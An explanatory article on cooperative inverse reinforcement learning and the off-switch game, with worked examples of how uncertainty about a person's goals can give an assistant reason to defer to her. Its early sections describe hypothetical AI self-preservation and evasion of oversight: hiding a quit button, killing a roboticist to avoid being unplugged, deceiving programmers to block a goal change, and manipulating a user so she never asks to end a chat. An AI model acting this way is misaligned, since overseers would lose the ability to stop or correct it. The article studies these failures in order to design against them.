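# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and how to give AI assistants a reason to follow human instructions

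## What it means for an assistant to respond to instructions

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), also called the assistance game, is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing exactly what that person wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a formal statement of the value alignment problem, which is how to get a machine to pursue what people value rather than a faulty description of it. The model has two players, a human (H) and a robot (R), which can be software or a physical machine. H's standards determine both players' score, but only H knows them. The same four Berkeley researchers later used the model in the off-switch game to argue that such a robot would have a reason of its own to let a person stop it.

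Both models are based on the requirement that a system built to help a person should change course when that person tells it to. Suppose H asks R, a software assistant, to free up space on her laptop by deleting duplicate photographs. R flags 1,000 files and starts deleting them. After 400 deletions, H types "stop". She may have noticed that her edited copies are disappearing along with the true duplicates, or she may just need the laptop for a call. R cannot tell which. Either way, it should stop deleting and leave the other 600 files where they are until she says more.

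Ordinary software responds to an instruction to stop because a programmer wrote an interrupt into it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) grant that it is straightforward to make a simple agent shut down at the press of a button. They argue that problems arise when an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider other options, such as disabling the shutdown code or persuading its programmers not to press the button.

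### Why a fixed objective gets in the way

Suppose the programmers gave R one point for every flagged file it deletes and no points for anything else. This is a fixed objective, meaning R is certain that these points are all it should aim for. R gets 400 points if it stops now and 1,000 if it finishes. The points don't depend on H's message, so the message doesn't change which option scores higher.

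The problem gets worse if H can enforce her instruction. If there is an even chance that she closes the program at once, the expected utility of carrying on (the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities) is 0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 700. If R could first hide the "quit" button, losing only the time it needs for ten deletions, it would score 990, so a machine that picks the action with the highest expected utility would hide the button.

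Steve Omohundro made the general version of this argument well known. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, used the word "drives" for tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have unless their designers explicitly counteract them, and self-protection is one of them. His standard example is a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. Roboticists like to reassure people that they can always unplug the machine, but Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, points out that an unplugged robot plays no chess, so preventing the unplugging becomes a subgoal. If the robot predicts that the roboticist will keep trying, killing the roboticist becomes a subgoal too, because the utility function includes no penalty for murder. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the CIRL paper, has a shorter version: "you can't fetch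 the coffee if you're dead". A goal that the robot cannot reach once it is off is enough to produce this behavior, even without a survival instinct.

An instruction from H that changes the goal, such as "leave the duplicates, delete the blurry ones", runs into the same difficulty. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that maximises a utility function U and then learns that its programmers meant it to maximise a different one, U*. A future spent maximising U* scores poorly on U, so the agent has an incentive to prevent the change and perhaps to deceive the people trying to make it. Knowing what they meant does not remove this incentive, because doing what they meant does not in itself increase U.

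All this assumes that R maximises expected utility. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the usual defence from economics, that an agent behaving otherwise will waste resources by its own standards. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never end up anywhere better. He expects self-improving systems to find such flaws in themselves and remove them. This is a claim about how systems will develop under pressure, and it largely leaves open whether any particular assistant maximises expected utility.

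Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, admits that the argument for self-preservation fails for "perverse" goals such as turning oneself off, though he thinks these are irrelevant to most real systems. Russell writes that machines will act to preserve their existence given "more or less any definite objective". Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, picks up on the qualification "more or less" and explores making shutdown the system's primary goal, as a failsafe in case an AI turns out to be more capable than its makers expected.

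Philosophers have questioned whether having any goal at all gives an agent a reason to preserve itself. Gallow studied an agent with randomly selected desires and found no bias towards self-preservation, so we should give no better than even odds that its choices will promote its survival. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports this result but argues that an agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown without such a bias. If a goal takes time to reach, then shutdown before the end lowers the degree to which the agent reaches it, as a matter of logic. This reply looks right for assistants to the extent that their goals are not random, since people give them tasks and tasks take time.

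Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds a more serious gap. Staying on may help with one goal, but an agent can have many, and respect for human preferences may be among them. Resisting shutdown would then serve one goal and damage another, so we can't predict what the agent will do without knowing its goals and how much weight each carries. (Thorstad's main target is the further claim that AI systems would resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe, which needs even stronger premises.) The photograph assistant misbehaves because its objective leaves out H's wishes, which CIRL is meant to include.

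### Responsiveness, obedience, deference and corrigibility

Responsiveness means that a change in H's instruction changes what R does. Obedience means that R does what the instruction says. Deference means that R lets H make a decision that R could have made alone. Corrigibility, as Soares and colleagues use the word, means that R accepts or assists correction and shutdown without manipulating the people who correct it or shut it down.

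Responsiveness, obedience and deference can easily occur separately. An assistant that deletes files faster when H types "stop" is responsive but disobedient. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines responsiveness in a way that allows this: a policy responds to a variable if, in some circumstances, setting that variable to a different value would change the decision, regardless of the direction of the change. An assistant that asks before it deletes anything is deferring, though H has not yet given an order to obey.

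Obedience comes in degrees. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) measures it as the probability that R follows H's order. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) counts an agent as obedient only if a request to shut down leads to shutdown with probability one. The paper also describes how a machine could pass this test and still be out of control. A chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it might disobey by opening a new chat window after the user has asked to end the conversation. It might instead steer the conversation so that the user never asks, in which case it has broken no order but is still not corrigible.

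### The tools

A **reward function** assigns a number to each combination of situation and action, and it is easy to get wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recall a textbook vacuum robot that earns reward for the action of cleaning up dirt, so its best strategy is to repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt. In CIRL, the reward function contains a reward parameter, θ, which fixes what H wants. For the photographs, suppose θ has two possible values. Finishing the job is worth +1 to H if she only wants space, and −2 if she wants to keep the edited copies. Stopping now is worth 0 in both cases.

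A **policy** is a rule that specifies what to do in every situation. "Delete the next flagged file" is a policy, and "delete the next flagged file unless the last message was 'stop'" is another.

A **Markov decision process (MDP)** is the standard model of a decision that unfolds over time. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on the earlier history. An optimal policy maximises the expected value of

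R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, for instance, a reward of 1 on each of three successive steps is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. In an MDP, shutdown is a state the agent cannot leave. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the work of Turner and colleagues, who used this to state Omohundro's argument mathematically. In their version, policies that maximise average reward over the long run tend to avoid such states, because entering one rules out every other option.

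R's **prior** is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible values of θ before it observes H's actions. Suppose R gives 0.8 to "wants space" and 0.2 to "wants the edits". The expected value of finishing is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4, which is greater than 0, so R finishes. A robot that was certain the job was worth exactly 0.4 would do the same. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) notes that this holds for MDPs in general: if R cannot learn more about the reward, replacing its uncertainty with the average reward does not change its behaviour. So making a machine unsure of its goal does not change what it does unless it can also get evidence about the goal and treats H's actions as that evidence.

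A **partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP)** allows for this. The agent does not see the full state. It receives observations that depend on the state and uses them to revise its **belief**, which assigns a probability to each state the world might be in. Milli and colleagues model a supervised robot in this way. The hidden state is the state of the world together with θ, and at each step R observes the world and H's latest order. R therefore treats an order such as "stop" as an observation that it can use to revise its belief about θ.

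**Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL)** infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for good behaviour. A robot that watches a person go to the coffee machine every morning can infer that she values coffee highly. It should then bring her coffee rather than try to get coffee for itself, which is why cooperative IRL (CIRL) gives the robot the fixed objective of maximising the person's reward. Usually many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so IRL needs an assumption about how people choose. The simplest is that they always choose what is best for them.

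Since people make mistakes, most of this work assumes a **noisily rational human** instead, one who usually picks the better option and errs less often as more is at stake. Write Q(s, a; θ) for the expected total reward of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, given θ. Then

P(H chooses a) ∝ exp(Q(s, a; θ) / β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to": to get actual probabilities, divide by the sum of the same expression over all available actions. The parameter β measures how erratic H is. As β approaches 0 she always makes the best choice, and as β grows without limit her choices become completely random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace the use of this formula in IRL to Ramachandran and Amir in 2007 and to Ziebart and colleagues in 2008. When there are only two options, the chance of picking the worse one is 1 / (1 + exp(d/β)), where d is the difference in value.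 At β = 1 a person facing a difference of 1 errs about 27% of the time, and a person facing a difference of 5 errs less than 1% of the time.

H can type "stop" or let the job finish. To interpret the message, R calculates how likely she would be to type it under each value of θ. It then updates its belief by Bayes' rule, multiplying each prior probability by the likelihood of what it observed and rescaling the results to add up to one. The table shows the results for a careful H and an erratic one, using the prior and values above.

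| | β = 0.5 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "stop" if H only wants space | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Chance of "stop" if H wants the edits | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| R's belief, after "stop", that H wants the edits | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Expected value of finishing the job | −1.02 | +0.25 |

Suppose a human, H, sends a message telling an assistant, R, to stop deleting her photographs. If R believes H is careful, it concludes from the message that the job is not worth finishing, and it stops without needing a rule that requires obedience. If R believes she is erratic, the message barely changes its belief about whether the job is worth finishing, and it keeps deleting the photographs.

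Researchers disagree about how far an assistant should defer to people, and why. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell emphasise that a machine has a reason to defer to people if it is uncertain about the goal and takes them to be reasonably good at judging their own interests. Milli and colleagues argue that, at least in principle, a robot that sometimes disobeys a fallible person can serve her better than one that never does. Soares and colleagues doubt that uncertainty about the utility function can ever ensure that a machine accepts correction. Carey and Everitt make obedience a separate condition, and Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives deference its own objective, which takes priority over the task.

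## How cooperative inverse reinforcement learning works

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two faults in using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) alone to give a machine the right goal. One is that a robot that adopted a coffee drinker's reward function would try to get coffee for itself. Cooperative IRL (CIRL) fixes this by having the robot maximise the drinker's reward instead.

The other fault is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person does the task as efficiently as she would alone, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A person who wanted the robot to take over would explain the steps, show it where the spare coffee is and warn it about leaving the pot on the heating plate. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or make a bad first cup under her guidance. Plain IRL can't model any of this, because the robot only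 watches and the person behaves as if it were not there. CIRL makes them two players in one game, so each can take the other into account.

### The hidden-goal model

Earlier work had already modeled a machine that helps someone whose goal it cannot see. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes a hidden-goal Markov decision process, in which a person picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open. The assistant sees the world and the person's actions, but not the goal. The two take turns, and the assistant's score is the person's reward. After each of the person's actions, the assistant updates its probabilities for the goals by Bayes' rule and looks for something useful to do. In one test the assistant opened doors for a person moving between rooms, and in another it offered a computer user shortcuts to the folder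 she seemed to be heading for.

This can work very well when wrong guesses are harmless. Fern and colleagues analyse a restricted version in which a bad offer carries no penalty and the person always accepts a good one. The assistant offers the help that suits the largest share of the goals that are still possible. Each rejected offer rules out at least half of them, so with 1,024 equally weighted folders the assistant makes at most 10 wrong offers before it knows which folder she wants.

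In this model, the person is part of the environment. The modeller gives her a fixed policy, which sets the probability of each action for each goal and state of the world. The policy can be a poor one, so the model can describe a clumsy person, but she never chooses an action because of what the assistant would learn from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see this as the key difference from CIRL, where the person is a decision-maker who knows that a robot is trying to help her, so she may have a reason to teach it.

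### The game, term by term

Formally, a CIRL game is a two-player Markov game with identical payoffs, an MDP in which two players act and both receive the same reward. The table below lists the parts of the definition, with an example in the right-hand column from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018). H and R are cooking together, and H wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes). The example doesn't let her say which, to mimic the difficulty people have in stating what they want.

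| Part of the game | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | World states, which both players see | How many units (0, 1 or 2) of each ingredient are ready |
| Aᴴ and Aᴿ | The actions open to H and to R | Prepare bread, meat or tomatoes, or do nothing |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | The counts rise by whatever the two prepare |
| Θ | The possible reward parameters; only H sees the true one, θ | Sandwich or soup |
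| r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | The reward that both players receive | 1 if they make the meal H wants, otherwise 0 |
| P₀ | The probability of each starting state and θ | Nothing is ready, and the two meals are equally likely |
| γ | The discount factor | A later meal is worth less |

Before the game starts, the starting state and θ are drawn at random from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only H sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state and choose their actions at the same time. They then receive the same reward and see each other's actions, and the world moves to its next state. Both players' policies can use the whole history of states and actions, but only H's can also use θ. R's policy cannot use the rewards, so R has to learn about θ from H's behaviour.

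Suppose H wants soup. On the first step R prepares bread, which both recipes use, and H prepares tomatoes. Only the soup contains tomatoes, so R's belief that she wants soup rises from 0.5 to 1. On the second step R prepares the meat and H prepares the rest of the tomatoes. The soup is ready and both players receive a reward of 1.

If H wants a sandwich, she starts with bread. Both meals contain bread, so a person who ignored R might start with it either way. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) points out that R can still conclude that she wants a sandwich, because if she had wanted soup, she would have made that clear by starting with tomatoes. With this understanding, they can finish either meal in two steps. If H had started with meat, R would have had to guess which meal she wanted, and the meal could have taken a third step.

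H teaches and R learns because each gets more reward when R knows what H wants, although the definition of CIRL doesn't require them to. Researchers on "optimal teaching" study how to choose examples that train a learner quickly, with fast learning as the objective. In CIRL, H teaches only to the extent that it increases her reward, so if R already knows enough to help, she cooks without teaching.

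The shared reward also separates CIRL from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which an employer tries to design incentives for an employee. The two can come into conflict because the employee has desires of her own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that in AI the conflict arises entirely from the gap in information, since if we could write down the correct reward function, we could program it into the machine. CIRL therefore assumes that engineers can build a robot that aims at H's reward, and is a model of how such a robot would behave while it was still unsure what that reward is.

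### Why the robot needs only its belief

The natural solution to a CIRL game is an optimal policy pair, one policy for H and one for R that together earn the highest expected reward. The general version of this problem, for cooperating players with private information, is called a decentralised POMDP. It is extremely hard because each player has to keep track of what the other may have seen and may believe about them. The problem is NEXP-complete, and general algorithms for it take time that grows as an exponential of an exponential.

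Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty with a method from control theory. The method adds an imaginary coordinator who sees what both players see but does not know θ. At each step the coordinator gives R an action and gives H a rule that covers every possible θ, such as "prepare bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". H applies the rule to her own θ. Because the coordinator is a single decision-maker who cannot see part of the state, the two-player game becomes an ordinary POMDP. Its |S| · |Θ| hidden states are the pairs (s, θ). The kitchen example has 27 possible sets of counts and 2 meals, so it has 54 hidden states.

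Their first theorem is that for every policy pair in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same total reward. The proof relies on R having no private information. The coordinator can therefore work out anything R would do, and R can work out anything the coordinator would tell it. H can also work out the coordinator's rule and apply it to θ.

A CIRL game is much easier to solve than the general problem because the only private fact is θ, which H learns once, at the start. If both players made private observations throughout the game, the coordinator would have to treat every possible history of those observations as part of the hidden state. With two possible observations at each step, a player would have 1,024 possible histories after 10 steps and over a million after 20. In a CIRL game the hidden part of the problem never grows, which removes an exponential factor from its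 complexity.

It also follows that R does not have to remember everything that has happened. In any POMDP, the decision-maker can act optimally if it knows only its current belief about the hidden state. In CIRL both players can see s, so only θ is hidden from R. There is therefore an optimal policy pair in which R's action depends only on the current state and its belief about θ. This belief is a sufficient statistic for the history. H's action depends on the current state, R's belief and θ. She can calculate R's belief because she has seen everything R has seen.

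The reduced problem can still be very hard to solve. At each step, the coordinator has to choose a rule for H as well as an action for R, which gives it |Aᴿ| · |Aᴴ|^|Θ| options. In the kitchen, that is 64 options with two recipes and over four million with ten. Malik and colleagues later removed this exponential factor by calculating H's best response directly, but POMDPs are hard even without it. Fern and colleagues proved that the hidden-goal model is as hard in the worst case as POMDPs in general, even when the person's behaviour is fixed and the environment responds to actions deterministically.

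### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use apprenticeship games to study whether it matters in practice if H acts as a teacher or simply as an expert. An apprenticeship game is a CIRL game with a learning phase, in which H and R take turns, followed by a deployment phase, in which R acts alone. Their example is small enough to solve by hand.

H and R make paperclips and staples. H values a paperclip at θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple at 1 − θ, so p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q to her. R initially treats every value of θ as equally likely. Each of them moves once. H goes first and can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. R sees what she made and can then make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

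R's half of the problem is simpler. R will get no more evidence about θ, so by their second theorem it should act as if θ were equal to the average value of θ under its current belief. Suppose R knows that H makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3. If R sees H make two staples, then θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1/3, and R should act as if it were 1/6.

Now suppose H acts like an expert and makes whatever is worth most to her at that moment. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. At exactly 0.5 all three options are worth the same, and she makes one of each. R's best response is to copy her on a larger scale. After two staples, the average θ is 0.25, so 90 staples are worth 67.5 on average, compared with 50 for the mixed batch. After one of each, R concludes that θ is 0.5, so 50 of each are worth 50 and 90 of a single item are worth 45.

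But if R is going to respond like this, H should stop behaving like an expert. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00, so she loses 0.02 by making one of each. R then makes 50 of each, which are worth 50, instead of 90 staples, which are worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9, so she gains 4.1. When H takes R's response into account, she is choosing between the totals in this table.

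| H makes | R then makes | Total reward | Total if θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

Making one of each beats making two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), or when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.446). It beats making two paperclips when 51 > 92θ, or when θ is below 51/92 (about 0.554). H should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between these two values, whereas an expert does so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

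This new rule for H does not change what R should do. If H makes one of each, θ could be anywhere in the interval, but its average is still 0.5, so R still makes 50 of each. If H makes two staples or two paperclips, R has even more reason to make 90 of the same thing. Each policy is now the best response to the other, so the pair is an equilibrium. The expert and the robot that learns from her are not in equilibrium, because H can do better by changing her behaviour. The paper's third theorem is that in some apprenticeship games, the best way to teach a robot that expects expert demonstrations is to do something other than demonstrate expert behaviour.

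The example proves that teaching can earn more than expert demonstration, but the gain is tiny. Averaged over all values of θ, the expert and her robot earn 69, and the teaching pair earn about 69.27. H gains only when she is nearly indifferent between paperclips and staples, which happens about 11% of the time. If teaching has a larger benefit, it must be in problems where one demonstration leaves the robot with much still to learn about θ.

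### Teaching a robot to navigate

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot on a grid. Each square's reward was a weighted sum of features, and each feature measured how close the square was to a fixed point on the map. θ was the list of weights, which could be positive or negative. For the first half of the time, H steered the robot while R watched. Then R started again from a random square and had to earn as much reward as it could on its own. R estimated θ using a standard IRL method that modeled H as a noisy expert.

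They compared two versions of H. The expert collected as much reward as possible during her own half, so she went straight to the best square and stayed there. R learned where that square was and little else. The instructive version chose its path τ to maximise

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

where φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the path and φ_θ is the totals that R would expect to see, on average, from someone with H's true θ. The first term is the reward H collects on the way. The second is a penalty for giving R a misleading picture, and η sets how heavily it counts. In the example they illustrate, this H visited both of the high-reward areas on the map, and R ended up with a much better idea of what she valued.

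They ran both versions on the same 500 random values of θ, once with 3 features and once with 10. Their main measure was regret, the reward that R lost by acting on its estimate of θ instead of the true value. The statistic F, which compares the difference between the two kinds of demonstration with the remaining variation, was above 962 on every measure. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell reports that with 3 features, average regret was 11.3 after an expert demonstration and 0.2 after an instructive one. With 10 features, it was 16.1 and 4.3.

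With 10 features, the instructive demonstration reduced the distance between R's estimated weights and the true weights only from 15.3 to 13.3, but it reduced regret by almost three quarters. A robot can be wrong about much of what a person values and still serve her well, provided it is right about the things that affect its choices.

In a follow-up, the researchers varied how competent R assumed H to be, using a number λ that is higher the more reliable R takes H to be. If λ is 0, R thinks H moves at random, so it learns nothing from watching her. If λ is very large, R thinks she always takes the best possible path, so it can't distinguish between the many values of θ that have the same best path. Regret was lowest at intermediate values of λ. When R allows for some imperfection, it can treat a visit to the second-best area as a sign that H values it, a detour it has no good way to interpret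 if it expects perfection.

In all of these tests, H was a computer program that knew exactly how R would learn. The results therefore show how much a robot could gain from a person who taught in this way, but not whether people would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to gradually start teaching this way. If they are right, engineers who design a robot to learn from pure experts are making a wrong assumption about how its users will behave.

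Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) provide some evidence involving real people in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*. They trained two neural networks together to collect objects on a grid. Only the network standing in for the human knew which of two kinds of object to collect, and the two could communicate only by moving around. When the stand-in was penalised for each move, the pair scored 3.6 on average, compared with 1.2 for a stand-in working alone, and the assistant did most of the collecting. In other versions of the task, the assistant learned to seek out information and to ask a kind of question through its movements. Human users who replaced the stand-in scored significantly higher with the assistant than without it. The games were very simple, but nobody had programmed either network to teach or to ask, so the results support the claim that a shared reward and a hidden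 goal are enough to produce such behaviour.

### What an instruction is in this model

In a CIRL game, an instruction is an ordinary action by H, so "type 'stop'" belongs to Aᴴ just as "prepare tomatoes" does. Typing the word does not itself delete any photographs or earn any reward. R's best action depends only on the state of the world and its belief about θ, so the message can influence R only by changing that belief.

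In the photograph example, finishing is worth +1 if H only wants space and −2 if she wants her edited copies, as before. If p is the probability that she wants the edits, finishing is worth (1 − p) − 2p = 1 − 3p on average, so R should stop once p is above 1/3, which means odds of more than 1 to 2. R starts with p = 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. R will therefore stop if it thinks H is more than twice as likely to type "stop" when she wants the edits as when she doesn't.

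R gets no reward for obeying. It pays attention to the message because the message is evidence about the only thing R is trying to maximise. The off-switch game applies the same reasoning to an order to shut down. R would pay attention to other evidence for the same reason. If H moved one of her edited pictures back out of the trash without saying anything, R might learn as much from that as from an order.

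The definition puts two limits on this. First, θ stays the same for the whole game, so R has to interpret every order as evidence about a single, unchanging set of wishes. If H types "stop" because she needs the laptop for a call, the modeller must have included the call in the state of the world or let θ describe what she wants when a call comes in. Second, R can respond to H only while she can still act. In the deployment phase of an apprenticeship game she has no more moves, so R acts on its average θ, however unsure it still is.

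### Agreeing on what the signals mean

R can learn from H's actions only if it interprets them as she intends, and the mathematics does not guarantee that it will. Suppose typing does not affect the reward. H and R could use the obvious code, in which "stop" means that she wants her edits and silence means that she doesn't, or they could use the reverse. They would earn the same reward either way, so nothing in the game favours the obvious code. If H used one code and R used the other, R would delete the edited copies exactly when she wanted to keep them.

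Hadfield-Menell uses a similar case to prove that two players can each do the best they can, given what the other is doing, and still do badly together. H gives a demonstration on terrain that has no lava, and R will later have to choose between one area with lava and one without. H is equally likely to love or hate lava, and several routes are equally good for her demonstration. If she picks among them at random, R learns nothing about lava and might as well choose at random too. H can't improve the result alone, because R doesn't infer anything about lava from her route. Both would do better if one route meant "I like lava" and another meant "I don't", but they would have to change together and agree on which route meant which.

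Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the original paper. An optimal policy pair is the best that H and R could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before H learned θ, and computing one does not solve the game. The reduction to a POMDP assumes that someone can program both players. Engineers can program the robot but not the human, although the authors suggest that her half of the solution might help train people to be better teachers. They leave how two independent parties arrive at policies that suit each other to future work.

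*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) treats coordination as a challenge separate from computation. It gives learning rules that let a human and an assistant come to understand each other over many rounds without agreeing on a code beforehand. This works only if the human follows her own rule, which requires her to recompute a joint plan for both players from all of her past preferences.

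## The case that uncertainty about the goal gives a machine reason to defer

When H typed "stop" in the photograph example, R could only decide how to interpret the message. A more capable machine might act sooner to prevent her from stopping it. In the off-switch game, R has that option, and the question is whether it has any reason to take it.

### The game

R is considering a single action, which is worth U to H. U can be positive or negative. H knows U, but R has only a probability for each possible value. R moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action to H and wait. If it waits, H either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Both players receive the payoff in the table.

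| R's choice | If H would allow the action | If H would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for H | U | 0 |

"Act at once" covers anything that takes the decision away from H, including disabling the switch. Being switched off is worth 0 by convention, so U measures how much better or worse the action is than doing nothing.

This is a very small assistance game in which U corresponds to θ. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes it with a third player, Nature, who draws U at random at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that R could be unsure of U even if it knew H's tastes perfectly, because H may know something about the world that R doesn't.

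Suppose R is an assistant with access to H's email, and it finds two hotel bookings in her name for the same night. R could cancel the second one. Cancelling is worth +10 to H if the booking is a mistake and −30 if the room is for her mother. R thinks there is a 0.8 chance that it is a mistake, so cancelling is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2 on average, which is better than doing nothing. If R had to choose between those two options, it would cancel the booking.

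### Why waiting is never worse if H is rational

Let π(U) be the probability that H allows the action when it is worth U, and let E stand for an average over R's belief. Waiting is worth E[π(U)U], and R's best alternative is worth E[U] or 0, whichever is greater. The incentive to defer is the difference:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

A rational H allows the action if U is at least 0 and presses the switch otherwise. If R waits for her, it gets the same payoff as acting when U is positive, and 0 instead of a loss when U is negative. So compared with acting, R gains the average loss that H prevents, which is Pr(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]. Compared with switching itself off, R gains the average benefit of the actions she allows, which is Pr(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0]. Neither gain can be negative, so Δ, the smaller of the two, can't be negative either. If R thinks U could be either positive or negative,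 both gains are greater than zero and waiting is the only optimal choice.

This is the first theorem of the off-switch paper. In the hotel example, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 and cancelling at once is worth 2, so Δ is 6. This equals the expected loss that H prevents, 0.2 × 30. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version where H first sends R a signal about her preferences and R estimates her utility from it. It also concludes that R never disables the switch if H is fully rational.

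The theorem holds even if R is almost sure that the action is good, but Δ can then be very small. If R assigned a probability of 0.999 to the booking being a mistake, Δ would be 0.001 × 30 = 0.03. Waiting has no downside in this model, but a real assistant that waits loses time and interrupts people. If this reduced the value of waiting by more than 0.03, R would cancel the room without asking. A designer who wants to rely on this incentive therefore needs to know the size of Δ as well as its sign.

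The theorem also implies that R has no reason to switch itself off. Suppose R thought there was a 0.2 chance that the booking was a mistake. Cancelling would be worth −22, but asking H would be worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, because she would refuse if the room was for her mother. So R would ask about a plan that it expected to be harmful. This makes sense if interruptions don't bother H, but in practice an assistant that did this would be tiresome.

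### What R learns from H's decision

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a standard theorem about the value of information. Getting free information before a decision can't lower your expected payoff, because you can always ignore it. In the off-switch game, H's decision gives R the only information it needs, which is whether U is positive or negative.

There is one difference, which matters when H makes mistakes. Someone who reads a weather forecast can ignore it, but once R has waited it is committed to whatever H decides. We can see when this is a good idea by separating the cases in which she presses the switch from those in which she doesn't:

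value of waiting − value of acting = −Pr(H presses) × E[U | H presses]

value of waiting − value of switching off = Pr(H allows) × E[U | H allows]

The first difference is positive only if R would expect the action to be harmful after learning that H had pressed the switch, and the second only if R would expect it to be beneficial after learning that she had allowed it. So R has a positive incentive to wait for H's decision exactly when it would follow that decision of its own accord once it knew it. In the photograph example, R stopped if the message changed its belief enough. Here R leaves the switch alone because it can predict that H's decision will change its belief enough.

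If H decides by tossing a coin, R learns nothing about the booking from her decision, so it would still expect cancelling to be worth 2 after she had pressed the switch. Waiting would be worth only 1, because half the time she would stop an action that is worth 2 on average. More generally, if a random switch lets the action through with probability p, waiting is worth p × E[U], which can never be more than the larger of E[U] and 0, so R has no reason to wait.

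Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to explain the limited success of earlier work on the shutdown problem, in which Soares and colleagues looked for a utility function that would make an agent accept shutdown. They argue that the earlier model in effect treated the press of the shutdown button as a random event, unrelated to the value of what the agent was doing. If so, the best anyone could achieve was an agent that didn't care whether the button worked.

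### When H makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to show a big red off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. There is little uncertainty about what the car should do, and a toddler is unlikely to recognise a problem with its driving or respond sensibly. They point out that this argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because it depends on whether the passenger can judge the situation.

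In the hotel example, suppose H gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whichever answer is right. If the booking is a mistake, she allows the cancellation with probability 1 − ε. If the room is for her mother, she allows it with probability ε. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.2 × 30 × ε = 8 − 14ε

This is greater than 2 as long as ε is below 6/14, or about 0.43, so R should ask H even if she is wrong two times out of five. She does not need to be right more often than R. R would be right 80% of the time if it always assumed that the booking was a mistake, but its errors would be the more harmful kind.

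The margin is much smaller for a confident robot. If R assigned a probability of 0.999 to the booking being a mistake, it would cancel without asking unless ε was below about 0.003.

For the general case, the paper assumes that R's belief about U is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Take a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, with a rational H. Acting is worth 1. Waiting is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0, which for a normal distribution is

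μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ) = 1 × 0.691 + 2 × 0.352 = 1.396

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x and φ(x) is the height of its curve at x. So Δ is about 0.40.

The second theorem gives another way to calculate this, which also works if H makes mistakes:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(correction)

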